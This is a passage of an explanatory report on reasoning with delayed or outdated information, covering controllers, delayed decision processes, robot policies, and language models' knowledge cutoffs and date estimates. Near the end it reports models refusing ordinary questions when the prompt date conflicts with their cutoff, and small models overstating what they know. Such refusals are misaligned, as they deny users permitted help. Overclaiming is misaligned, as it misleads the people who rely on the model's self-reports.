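| Halves every 4 minutes | 43 requests per second |
| Stays constant | 80 requests per second |
| Doubles every 4 minutes | 173 requests per second |

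In the first case, the error would stay below 58 however long the delay. In the last case, it roughly doubles with every four minutes of additional delay. A better model cannot reduce these errors, because the controller does not yet have any information about the disturbance. Reducing them requires a shorter delay or a smaller disturbance.

The exception is a disturbance that follows a pattern. If the hot water supply cools by 1 degree at every step in a shower with a two-step delay, a person who only counts turns will misjudge the water by 2 degrees each time. They can notice this constant error and allow for it. *Newton-series-based observer-predictor control for disturbed input-delayed discrete-time systems* (2021) does this for disturbances that follow a polynomial in time. The classical predictor leaves a permanent error, but one that extrapolates the disturbance with a polynomial of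 high enough degree can bring the error to zero. Extrapolation would not have helped with server B's failure, because no visible trend preceded it.

### Delayed Markov decision processes

The equations so far describe quantities that change smoothly. Many agents instead choose among separate actions, such as restarting a server or waiting, and chance affects what follows. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the present state can ignore earlier states and actions.

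With a delay of τ steps, the agent knows only the state s(t − τ). As *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out, that state and the next action no longer determine the probabilities of what the agent will observe next, because the actions in between also matter. Adding those actions repairs the description:

augmented state = (s(t − τ), a(t − τ), …, a(t − 1))

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* traces the proof that augmenting the state works to Bertsekas in 1987 for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain in 1992 for delayed observations. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) adds that the reformulation preserves optimality. A standard learning algorithm can therefore be used unchanged if it receives the augmented state. The proof assumes that each reward arrives with its observation, since a reward that arrived sooner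 would reveal information about the present state.

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* describes how the augmented state changes when actions are delayed. At each step, the environment carries out the oldest action on the list of pending actions, and the agent adds a new one to the end. The reward depends on the action just carried out, not the one just chosen, so an algorithm that credited each reward to the latest choice would match rewards with the wrong actions.

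The difficulty is size. The number of augmented states is

|S| · |A|^τ

A robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 100 states without delay, 102,400 with a delay of five steps and about 105 million with a delay of ten. As the delay grows, a program that learns a separate value for each state soon has too little memory or experience to do so.

The agent can avoid this by converting the list into a belief, which is a probability for each possible present state. It starts from the last observed state and applies P once for each action since. Suppose the agent last observed a failed server two steps ago, then restarted it, then waited. If a restart works 90 percent of the time and a running server fails with a probability of 5 percent per step, the chance that the server is running now is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. Another restart would probably interrupt a working server,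 so it is worthwhile only if leaving a failed server down is at least 5.9 times as bad as restarting a working one.

*Blind Decision Making* (2020) uses a related rule, which chooses actions suited to the unobserved present state based on the best policy for the process without delay. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting reward. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) covers the case where the probabilities P are unknown and a program has to learn to forecast the belief.

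A belief has only |S| entries, however long the delay, but it omits how soon new observations will resolve the agent's uncertainty. An agent can hold the same belief in two situations even though it will learn the truth in one step in the first and in five steps in the second. Waiting is more attractive in the first, and only the full augmented state shows the difference.

### Shields that allow for delay

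An agent that acts on the most probable state will sometimes be wrong, and in some settings a single mistake is unacceptable. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces those that could lead to harm. An ordinary shield treats the latest state it has received as the present one, so if that information is old, it may approve an action that is no longer safe.

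Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to delayed observations by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The shield must account for every state that is possible given the last observation and the actions taken since. It may approve an action only if, from each of those states, the agent can keep avoiding harm under the same delay. The thesis tests these shields in a grid world and in Carla, a driving simulator.

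A shield's guarantee requires the agent to be cautious. On a grid where another vehicle can stay put or move one square per step, the vehicle may be in any of 5 squares after one step of delay, 13 after two and 25 after three. The shield must keep the agent out of all of them, even those the vehicle is unlikely to occupy. With a long enough delay, no action may be safe in every case. Unlike a belief, a shield doesn't require probabilities, but its guarantee fails if the vehicle can do something that the shield's model rules out.

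### Sensors with different ages

A machine's sensors can have different delays. Its camera image may be a tenth of a second old while its position estimate is a second old. Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026), in *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, tested what information helps a learned world model in this situation. They simulated three walking robots whose sensors updated every 1, 5 or 10 steps, and trained neural networks to predict what the sensors would show next. One version received only the latest reading from each sensor, the second also received the age of each reading, and the third also received the time until each sensor's next update.

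The time until the next update made no measurable difference. Anand and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of the error it removed compared with repeating the last reading, with 1 being perfect. When the simulated sensors kept supplying updates during a 50-step forecast, adding the update times changed the score by −0.0005, with a margin of ±0.0066. This agrees with theory, because a schedule that does not affect the robot contains no information about where the robot will be. Likewise, the shop's agent cannot infer whether server B is running from the time of the next status page.

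The result changed in a further test where updates affected the machine, because a command took effect only when a particular sensor was updated. Anand and colleagues compared two simulations that differed only in the time of this update, which made their true speeds differ by up to 9.14 units. The version with update times reproduced 7.31 units of this difference, while the version with ages alone reproduced 3.02. A predictor has to know when each pending command will take effect, and in this test the update schedule supplied that time.

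Anand and colleagues conclude that the age of a reading is also useful, but their results for the walking robots do not show this. When the robots received no further sensor data during the forecast, the average score was 0.82 without ages and 0.80 with them. This is probably because each network received the previous 32 steps and could infer from them when a reading had last changed. Ages did help in the test with delayed commands and irregular updates, where they raised the reproduced difference from 1.36 to 3.02 units. The experiments used small models and simulated measurements, not camera images.

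### Robots that act on old images

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model takes too long to run at every step, so it produces a chunk of movements at a time. To avoid pauses, the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. The model therefore bases the next chunk on an image taken before the robot's latest movements, and a robot picking up a cup from a moving conveyor belt reaches for where the cup used to be.

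Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DEFLECT*, measured 57 milliseconds for one such computation on a fast graphics card and 152 milliseconds on a slower one. At 30 movements per second, these are delays of two and five steps. Their remedy uses recordings of past tasks, which contain the later images that a working robot lacks. For each moment in a recording, a fixed copy of the model produces one chunk from the image at that moment and another from an image up to four steps later. The researchers then train the model to favour the second chunk when given only the earlier image. The model learns how scenes usually develop during the delay, and it needs no extra computation when the robot is at work.

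They tested this with the robot model GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for delays of one to four steps.

| Additional training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 84.9 | 69.3 | 50.4 |
| More of the original training | 91.7 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| Imitating chunks based on later images | 95.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 65.8 |
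| Preferring them to chunks based on old images | 93.6 | 91.1 | 85.3 | 73.1 |

At four steps, preference training added 22.7 percentage points, but about half of this came from additional training of any kind. The gain was only 1.4 points for a model already trained to allow for delay. On real robots, the method retrieved a cup from a conveyor belt in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for a model that did not allow for delay. VLASH, an earlier method that updates the robot's own position but keeps the old image, succeeded in 26 attempts, three fewer than the newer method, a difference that could easily be chance.

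*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the state predictor. It trains a separate network that takes the robot model's internal representation of the old image and the movements the robot will make before the next chunk begins, and predicts the representation at that moment. The robot model then plans from this prediction. As in the augmented state, the inputs are the last observation and the actions since.

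On LIBERO, they compared prediction with eight other methods at longer delays. As the delay rose from five steps to fifteen, the success rate of SmolVLA, a small robot model, fell from 77 to 72 percent with prediction and from 78 to 54 percent without correction. For the larger π0.5, it fell from 96 to 58 percent with prediction and from 95 to 32 percent without correction. Prediction gave the best result in five of the six combinations of model and delay, and added less than 10 milliseconds of computation per chunk.

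The results for VLASH show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. With π0.5, VLASH averaged 96 percent at delays of one to four steps in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but only 53 percent at five steps in Qu and colleagues' tests, well below the uncorrected model. One extra step of delay is unlikely to explain such a drop, so differences in training probably matter too.

A robot can divide the work so that only slowly changing information is old, instead of predicting the present. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) describes a system in which a large model interprets the scene and the instruction at intervals and stores the result in a memory. A small, fast model chooses the movements from the current images and the latest memory. During training, Dey and colleagues paired current images with memories made from older images, and gave the fast model the age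 of each memory.

This training proved essential, as their results on LIBERO show. Each figure is the percentage of successful attempts out of 500.

| Age of memory in training | Always current | New memory every 0.2 s | Every 0.4 s | Every 1 s | Every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always current | 81.8 | 63.0 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 8 steps | 79.5 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 to 40 steps | 85.2 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
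| 1 to 80 steps | 81.0 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.5 |

The fast model in the first row also received current images, but it had not been trained on old memories and failed almost completely when it had to use one. Training on a narrow range of memory ages helped only within roughly that range. In most of these tasks, objects stay where they are until the robot moves them, so a memory of the task remains useful for longer than it would for objects on a conveyor belt.

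Dey and colleagues also tested an event that neither system could have predicted. When the robot's hand came within 10 centimetres of an object, the simulator moved the object 5 centimetres to the side. A conventional model that had to finish each full computation before responding succeeded in 9.5 percent of attempts, down from 83.2 percent in the standard tests. The divided system succeeded in 51.5 percent, down from 89.4 percent, because its fast model received new images soon enough to change course.

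## What a language model knows about its own cutoff and today's date

A robot can tell how old its latest image is by comparing the image's timestamp with its clock. To tell how old its knowledge from training is, a language model needs to know when that knowledge ends and what today's date is. It can't reliably learn either from training, because the knowledge has no sharp end and all the training data predates the model's first conversation.

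### Why recent months are thin

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. If a developer collects training data at the end of June 2026, an election from June 2025 will have produced a year of analysis, court rulings and encyclopedia edits, but an election from June 2026 will have produced only a few weeks of news. The model learns much less about the second election. Over the last months before the cutoff, it knows less about events the later they happened.

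*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions made from daily news. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, but accuracy began to fall faster around then in all the models. The paper suggests that common training collections contain too much text from before that date, and that after ChatGPT appeared, more websites began to block web crawlers.

A model may also know some facts from after its stated cutoff. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of general text, then train it on smaller collections, such as example conversations and people's ratings of answers, which can contain newer facts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a stated cutoff may cover only pre-training. Their example is a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023, which at first answered that it had no record of a meeting between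 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation, to give the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit.

The table separates three dates that people often confuse, using Claude Sonnet 4 as an example.

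| Date | Meaning | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | The date the developer publishes | January or March 2025, depending on the source |
| Effective cutoff | The date at which knowledge of a subject ends in tests | December 2024 for news, after an earlier drop in February 2023 |
| Release date | The day the model becomes available | May 2025 |

A stated cutoff can have two meanings. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the end of the training data from the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025, and the reliable date was January 2025. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave March 2025 as the reliable date, while a benchmark that lists developers' dates lists January. The release date is a firmer limit than either cutoff date. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a model cannot have learned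 anything in training after its release, although a later system prompt can still give it newer facts.

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

*Dated Data* (2024) estimated models' effective cutoffs by measuring how well they predicted the words of documents from successive months. For New York Times articles, predictions became worse starting with those from early 2020, when the last web crawl in the models' training data ended. But this method needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies do not release.

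Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which requires only a model's answers. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Each model could reply "I don't know", and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human judges.

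An algorithm called PELT then looks for the dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It divides the series into segments and chooses the division that minimises

(misfit within all segments) + β · (number of breaks)

The misfit measures how far scores lie from their segment's average. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break whenever a week's scores are high or low by chance. The algorithm doesn't need the number of breaks in advance, so it can detect a gradual loss of knowledge as several breaks.

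| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

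The gap between the measured cutoff and the developer's stated cutoff is largest for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 about ten months before the stated date. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 for the period before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its knowledge of the nearly two years before the final drop was therefore weaker but still substantial.

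At least a dozen models from nine companies have their first break in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early breaks like this one reflect separate training stages, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as the spread of crawler blocking, or harder questions in the benchmark from that date on.

Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer and none gave a later one. This would happen if the training data contained little text from the months just before the cutoff, because those months would look much like the period after it. It could also happen if the training data included example conversations copied from older models.

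Models also differ in how often they decline questions about the period after their knowledge ends. After their last breaks, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 percent of the questions and Grok-4 77 percent, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32 percent and the small Gemma 3 4B 13 percent. The last two models mostly kept answering, so their output didn't show where their knowledge ended. Refusals also complicate the measurement, because developers may train a model to decline questions about a period it partly knows.

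### What models claim to know

Outside tests would matter less if a model could report which facts it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly figures such as inflation, share prices, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one task the model had to choose the correct value from a short list, such as 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent for inflation in June 2023. In another task each value appeared twice, once labelled as something the model knew and once as a guess.

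Some economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model can get them right by repeating the previous value. Qian and colleagues excluded numerical facts that can be answered this way, which left 1,340 facts for measuring knowledge. Guessing would get about 27 percent of these right.

| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
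|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The claims carry some information, since every model was right more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it denied knowing it. GPT-5's claims to know were nearly always justified, but its denials were weak evidence that it didn't know. Among the facts it denied knowing, it correctly answered 75 percent of those from the period it knew about and 33 percent of those from after that period. The two small Qwen models instead overstated their knowledge, claiming to know roughly 70 percent of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

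The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates how much GPT-5 understates its knowledge. A model may be able to pick Intel's closing price from four options but not produce it unaided, in which case "I do not know this value" is a fair reply. Consistent with this, the gap between correct choices and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose correctly 59 percent of the time and claimed to know 5 percent of the prices, and it nearly vanished for interest-rate decisions.

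Qian and colleagues also compared when each model stopped answering correctly with when it stopped claiming knowledge. For GPT-5, both happened in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B dropped to chance after the second quarter of 2021 but kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters longer. With a different threshold, Llama's gap hardly changed, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

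*LLMLagBench* used news questions to test the same Llama model and found the last break in September 2023. The model's effective cutoff for monthly economic figures was more than two years earlier than for headlines, probably because far fewer texts repeat an exact exchange rate than the outcome of a major story. An agent that handles prices or software versions should expect its knowledge to end well before its stated cutoff, even if it can discuss the news of that month.

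### Detecting outdated answers

A model can also answer confidently with a fact that is no longer true. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They wrote 3,511 questions about who governs a place, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company in a given year, and compared the answers with dated records of every holder. They used the comparison to sort the answers into five main categories, shown here with examples from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

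| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
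| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

An obsolete-current answer names the person who held the post at the model's training cutoff. A stale-recall answer names someone who had already left by then, so it was out of date even relative to the training data. A confabulated answer names someone who is not on record as ever holding the post. In all six models tested, confabulated names outnumbered both kinds of outdated answer combined, so the typical error about a changed fact had never been true.

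Checking a model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words, catches invented names better than outdated ones. The average uncertainty was 1.12 for stable correct answers, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of uncertainty missed 55 percent of the outdated answers, because the model had learned them.

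Elbadry and colleagues instead trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity. At the first word of the answer, it takes the list of numbers h that represents the model's state at one layer and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from examples labelled by whether the fact had changed since the cutoff, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen changed fact scored higher than an unchanged one. Random scores would give 50 percent. The probe reached 83 to 95 percent on facts it had not seen, depending on the model, while methods based on uncertainty or on general signs of error averaged 49 to 57 percent.

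A probe cannot detect an event that the model never read about. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the activity instead reflects the model's own state of knowledge. They asked pairs of models identical questions about positions whose holder changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons.

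A simpler possibility is that each probe mainly measures how far the question's year lies beyond its model's cutoff. Such a probe would do well on both tests, because its labels depend on that model's cutoff and the post is more likely to have changed hands in later years. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 7 percentage points on average, but even within that period, later years contain more changes. Comparing each probe with a predictor given only the year would help to test this explanation.

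The models are also small and old, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models. The probe needs labelled examples and access to a model's internal activity, so outside users of a commercial model cannot apply it. The models also don't seem to use the signal. When the researchers removed a related direction from Llama 2's activity, none of 300 answers changed.

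### The year a model assumes

Recognising an outdated fact also requires some idea of the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found two such ideas in the same model. They measured the first by having a model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". A model normally continues with "was" or "were" for past years and with "is", "are" or "will" for later ones. The first year for which the second group is more probable is the present year implied by the model's grammar.

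The year that a model's grammar treats as the present by default is roughly its training cutoff. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the two were within 0.85 years of each other on average. Cutoff estimates made by applying the method from *Dated Data* to Wikipedia text were off by 2.71 years.

For the second measure, the researchers asked for the current year in ten different wordings. Before the later training stages, answers from the small model OLMo 2 1B averaged 2011 and varied by 15 years. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. That year came largely from the examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in them, the model gave the current year as 2223, though its grammar still implied that the present was 2022.

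Putting a year in the system prompt also affects the year a model states more than the year its grammar implies. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of the model to read the year there and tested it on 351 years between 1900 and 2250. It stated the given year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases, but its grammar matched that year in only 1.7 percent. The newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B always stated the given year, and its grammar matched in 53 percent of cases. Editing the model's weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by its grammar, but never both at once.

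The models had at most 27 billion parameters, many of the target years were absurd, and verb tense is only an indirect sign of which facts a model will use. But the experiment shows why a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that a model will reason from that year.

### What a date in the prompt changes

Vietnam's provincial reform provides a more practical test. On 1 July 2025 the country merged its 63 provinces into 34, so that Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models about the reform and about addresses it affected. At least 20 models knew about the reform. But when asked which province an old address belongs to, with no date in the question, 14 of those models gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of cases. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100 percent.

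The position of the date mattered. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question, in a phrase such as "as of", seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen added this comparison after seeing their first results and ran it once on 80 addresses, so the figures are rough. The old addresses may also have made the models more likely to give old provinces. Still, an operator can easily apply the finding by having the harness put the date next to any question whose answer may have changed.

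Stating a date in the prompt does not change which facts a model learned in training. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested GPT-5 with prompts that gave a date just before each economic figure came out. The share of outcomes that GPT-5 labeled as already known fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy only slipped from 76 to 75 percent, because it had started to label remembered figures as predictions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes what a model would have to ignore to answer from an earlier date, including direct facts, the consequences of later events, and newer meanings of words. For a date before 2021, for example, it would have to ignore the newer meaning of "delta variant".

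The date also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. Many models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the model's input and often inserts today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only this date for six models on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. When the date changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent, about as many as a purely technical change in how many questions the computer processes together. The switches mostly cancelled out, so overall scores moved by only about 2 percentage points.

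The date can also change the results of safety tests. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Llama-3.2-3B on one date and repeated them on eight other plausible dates. Between 68 and 85 percent still drew harmful answers. If a developer repeats a failed safety test a week later and it passes, the change of date may be the only reason.

Implausible dates can do more damage. The researchers searched for the dates that changed each model's output most, and one in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general knowledge score by 36.5 percentage points. The Llama models often refused to answer because the date conflicted with the cutoff in their template. The other four models showed no clear loss. Two dates typical of a faulty clock, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no unusual harm to any of the six models.

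An inserted date can itself be stale. Llama-3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date. An agent that runs on it in December 2026 without a supplied date starts every task with a date more than two years old.

### Estimating today's date without a clock

Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 runs in a harness that gives it no date, but its instructions include its cutoff and its developer's usual release pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026. Today's date is then

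today = cutoff + gap before release + time in use since release

Today's date can't be the model's cutoff date, because nobody could use the model before its release. Earlier models came out about two to five months after their cutoffs. For Claude Sonnet 4 the gap was two to four months, depending on which stated cutoff one uses, and for Claude Fable 5 it was a little over four months. We can suppose that every gap in this range is equally likely.

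How long a model stays in use is harder to estimate. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least 1 September 2027, a year after its release. But Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as the latest version after only 12 weeks, and many users switch when a new version appears. The table compares two assumptions, counting from the end of June 2026.

| Time in use | Middle estimate | 90% range | Chance that it is already 2027 |
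|---|---|---|---|
| Any time within 12 months of release, equally likely | Mid-April 2027 | Late October 2026 to early October 2027 | 79% |
| Any time within 3 months of release, equally likely | End of November 2026 | Late September 2026 to early February 2027 | 22% |

The most probable year depends on how long people keep using the model, which the model cannot learn from its training data. If a user insists on a single answer, the model should give one and mention the uncertainty. The cutoff does not narrow the answer further, since Anthropic lists the same cutoff month for the newer Fable 5.2.

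Evidence from the task can narrow the range. If the agent opens a file with a reliable timestamp of 20 November 2026, today's date cannot be earlier. Under the second assumption, the middle estimate moves to about 20 December. But the newest date in the context is only a lower limit, because the file may be months old.

An error in the assumed cutoff shifts the whole range by the same amount. If the model had relied on its own estimate of its cutoff, the resulting date would probably have been too early. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a cutoff nine months before the one its developer stated. An agent that can run commands can avoid the calculation by reading the computer's clock.

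## Estimating whether a belief still holds

An agent that knows today's date can work out how old its beliefs are. To judge whether an old belief is still true, it also needs to know how quickly facts of that kind change. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), an economics paper, uses the age of an agent's last observation to turn that observation into probabilities for the present.

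### The survival formula

Suppose a fact has a constant chance λ per unit of time of ceasing to be true. The probability S that it still holds then shrinks at the rate

S′(t) = −λ · S(t)

If the agent confirmed the fact at time zero, S starts at 1, and the solution is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The chance that the belief is stale is q = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the fact changes and t is the belief's age. At a change rate of 0.01 per hour, a fact lasts 100 hours on average. The chance that it still holds is 79 percent after a day and 19 percent after a week. The shop agent's note that server A holds the spare copy of the order database was three weeks old. If shops rearrange their servers about once a year, the note had a 94 percent chance of still being correct.

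The time t is measured from the last check, not from when the fact became true. If the change rate is constant, a fact that has been true for ten years is as likely to change tomorrow as one that became true yesterday, so a check that confirms the fact resets t to zero. For knowledge from training, t is measured from the effective cutoff for the subject, which may be well before the stated cutoff.

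A plan that rests on several facts fails if any of them has changed. If they change independently, the probability that all of them still hold is

e^(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λₙtₙ))

If a plan depends on ten independent facts, each 98 percent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 82 percent. But facts often change together. If the hosting company moves the shop's servers to a new data centre, their addresses, commands and prices may all change on the same day. The chance that all ten facts hold is then between 82 and 98 percent, and one failed check is a reason to doubt the other nine.

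### Facts that change back

Some facts become true again. A road closes and reopens, or a supplier runs out of an item and restocks it. Let μ be the rate at which a changed fact returns to its old value. The chance q that the belief is stale then changes at the rate

q′(t) = λ · (1 − q(t)) − μ · q(t)

and, starting from q₀, the solution is

q(t) = q∞ + (q₀ − q∞) · e^(−(λ + μ)t), where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)

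*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) uses this formula in a system that decides when an agent should recheck its memory. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.03 per hour, the doubt q reaches 15 percent after a day and levels off at q∞ = 25 percent. Without the return rate μ, q would be 21 percent after a day and would keep rising toward 100 percent.

### Estimating the change rate

The simplest way to estimate how often something changes is to divide the number of past changes by the time observed. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, use this method to infer that a web page with four changes in four months changes about once a month. But Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, point out that periodic checks miss changes. If a page changes three times between two checks, the second check reveals only one change.

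They use a correction that Cho and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, which relies on the checks that found nothing new. If checks are a time C apart, each finds the page unchanged with probability e^(−λC). The share of unchanged checks estimates this probability. For n checks, of which X found a change, solving for λ gives

λ ≈ −ln((n − X + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) / C

The added halves keep the logarithm finite when every check finds a change. If 60 of 100 daily checks find a new price, the simple count gives 0.6 changes per day, while the corrected estimate is 0.91.

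Both estimates are zero if no check has found a change, which would mean the fact never changes. Thirty days without a change are weak evidence for that, since a fact with a change rate of 0.1 per day has a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. An agent with such a short history can borrow the rate of similar facts. It may also be able to guess the rate from the wording of the sentence that states the fact. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) trained small language models to do this, for example by adding ", lasting" and two blanks to a statement and having the model fill in a number and a unit of time.

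The formula fails when changes come in bursts, because no single rate describes them. Suppose a software team changes a setting ten times on one release day each month and leaves it alone otherwise. The average rate is one change every three days, which gives the setting a 72 percent chance of surviving any given day. In fact, it is certain to survive every day except release day, when it is certain to change. An agent that uses the average will check too often for most of the month and far too rarely on release day. Regular schedules cause a similar problem. A price list that changes every midnight is certain to hold until then, no matter what time that day the agent last read it.

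A constant rate of change describes real web pages better over days than over hours. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked about 720,000 pages every day for four months. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the times between changes closely followed the curve that a constant rate predicts. Grimes and O'Brien fetched 29,000 pages that changed more often, checking them every hour. Many changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours, changes were rarer at night and at weekends, and nearly a fifth fitted an hourly schedule better than a constant rate. An agent can allow for such patterns by using separate rates for working hours and nights, or by raising the rate for a while after it sees a change.

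### When a recheck pays

An agent with a doubtful belief can use it, withhold it or recheck it. Let ℓ be the cost of acting on a false belief and g the gain the agent forgoes by withholding a true one. The expected loss is qℓ if the agent uses the belief and (1 − q)g if it withholds it. Without more information, the agent should choose the smaller loss. A reliable recheck avoids that loss, so it is worth

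min(qℓ, (1 − q)g)

The two losses are equal at q = g / (g + ℓ). The agent should use an unchecked belief when q is below this value and withhold it when q is above.

For a fact with λ = 0.01 per hour, ℓ = 100 and g = 20, the losses are equal when q = 20/120, or one in six. The belief reaches that point after ln(1.2)/0.01, or about 18 hours.

| Hours since last check | Chance that the belief is stale | Loss from using it | Loss from withholding it | Value of a recheck |
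|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6% | 5.8 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| 18.2 | 17% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 24 | 21% | 21.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 72 | 51% | 51.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 168 | 81% | 81.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

After 18 hours, the agent should no longer use the fact unchecked. The fact still has an 83 percent probability of being true, but a mistake costs five times as much as a missed opportunity. If a recheck costs 5, it is worthwhile from about 5 to 139 hours after the last one. Earlier, the belief is almost certainly good enough to use, and later it is so likely to be false that the agent should drop it. A recheck that costs more than 16.7 is never worthwhile.

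A belief stays usable for longer if the fact it describes can change back. With a return rate of 0.03 per hour, the agent may use the belief unchecked for about 27 hours instead of 18. With a return rate of 0.06, q never exceeds one in seven, so using the belief is better than withholding it, however old it is.

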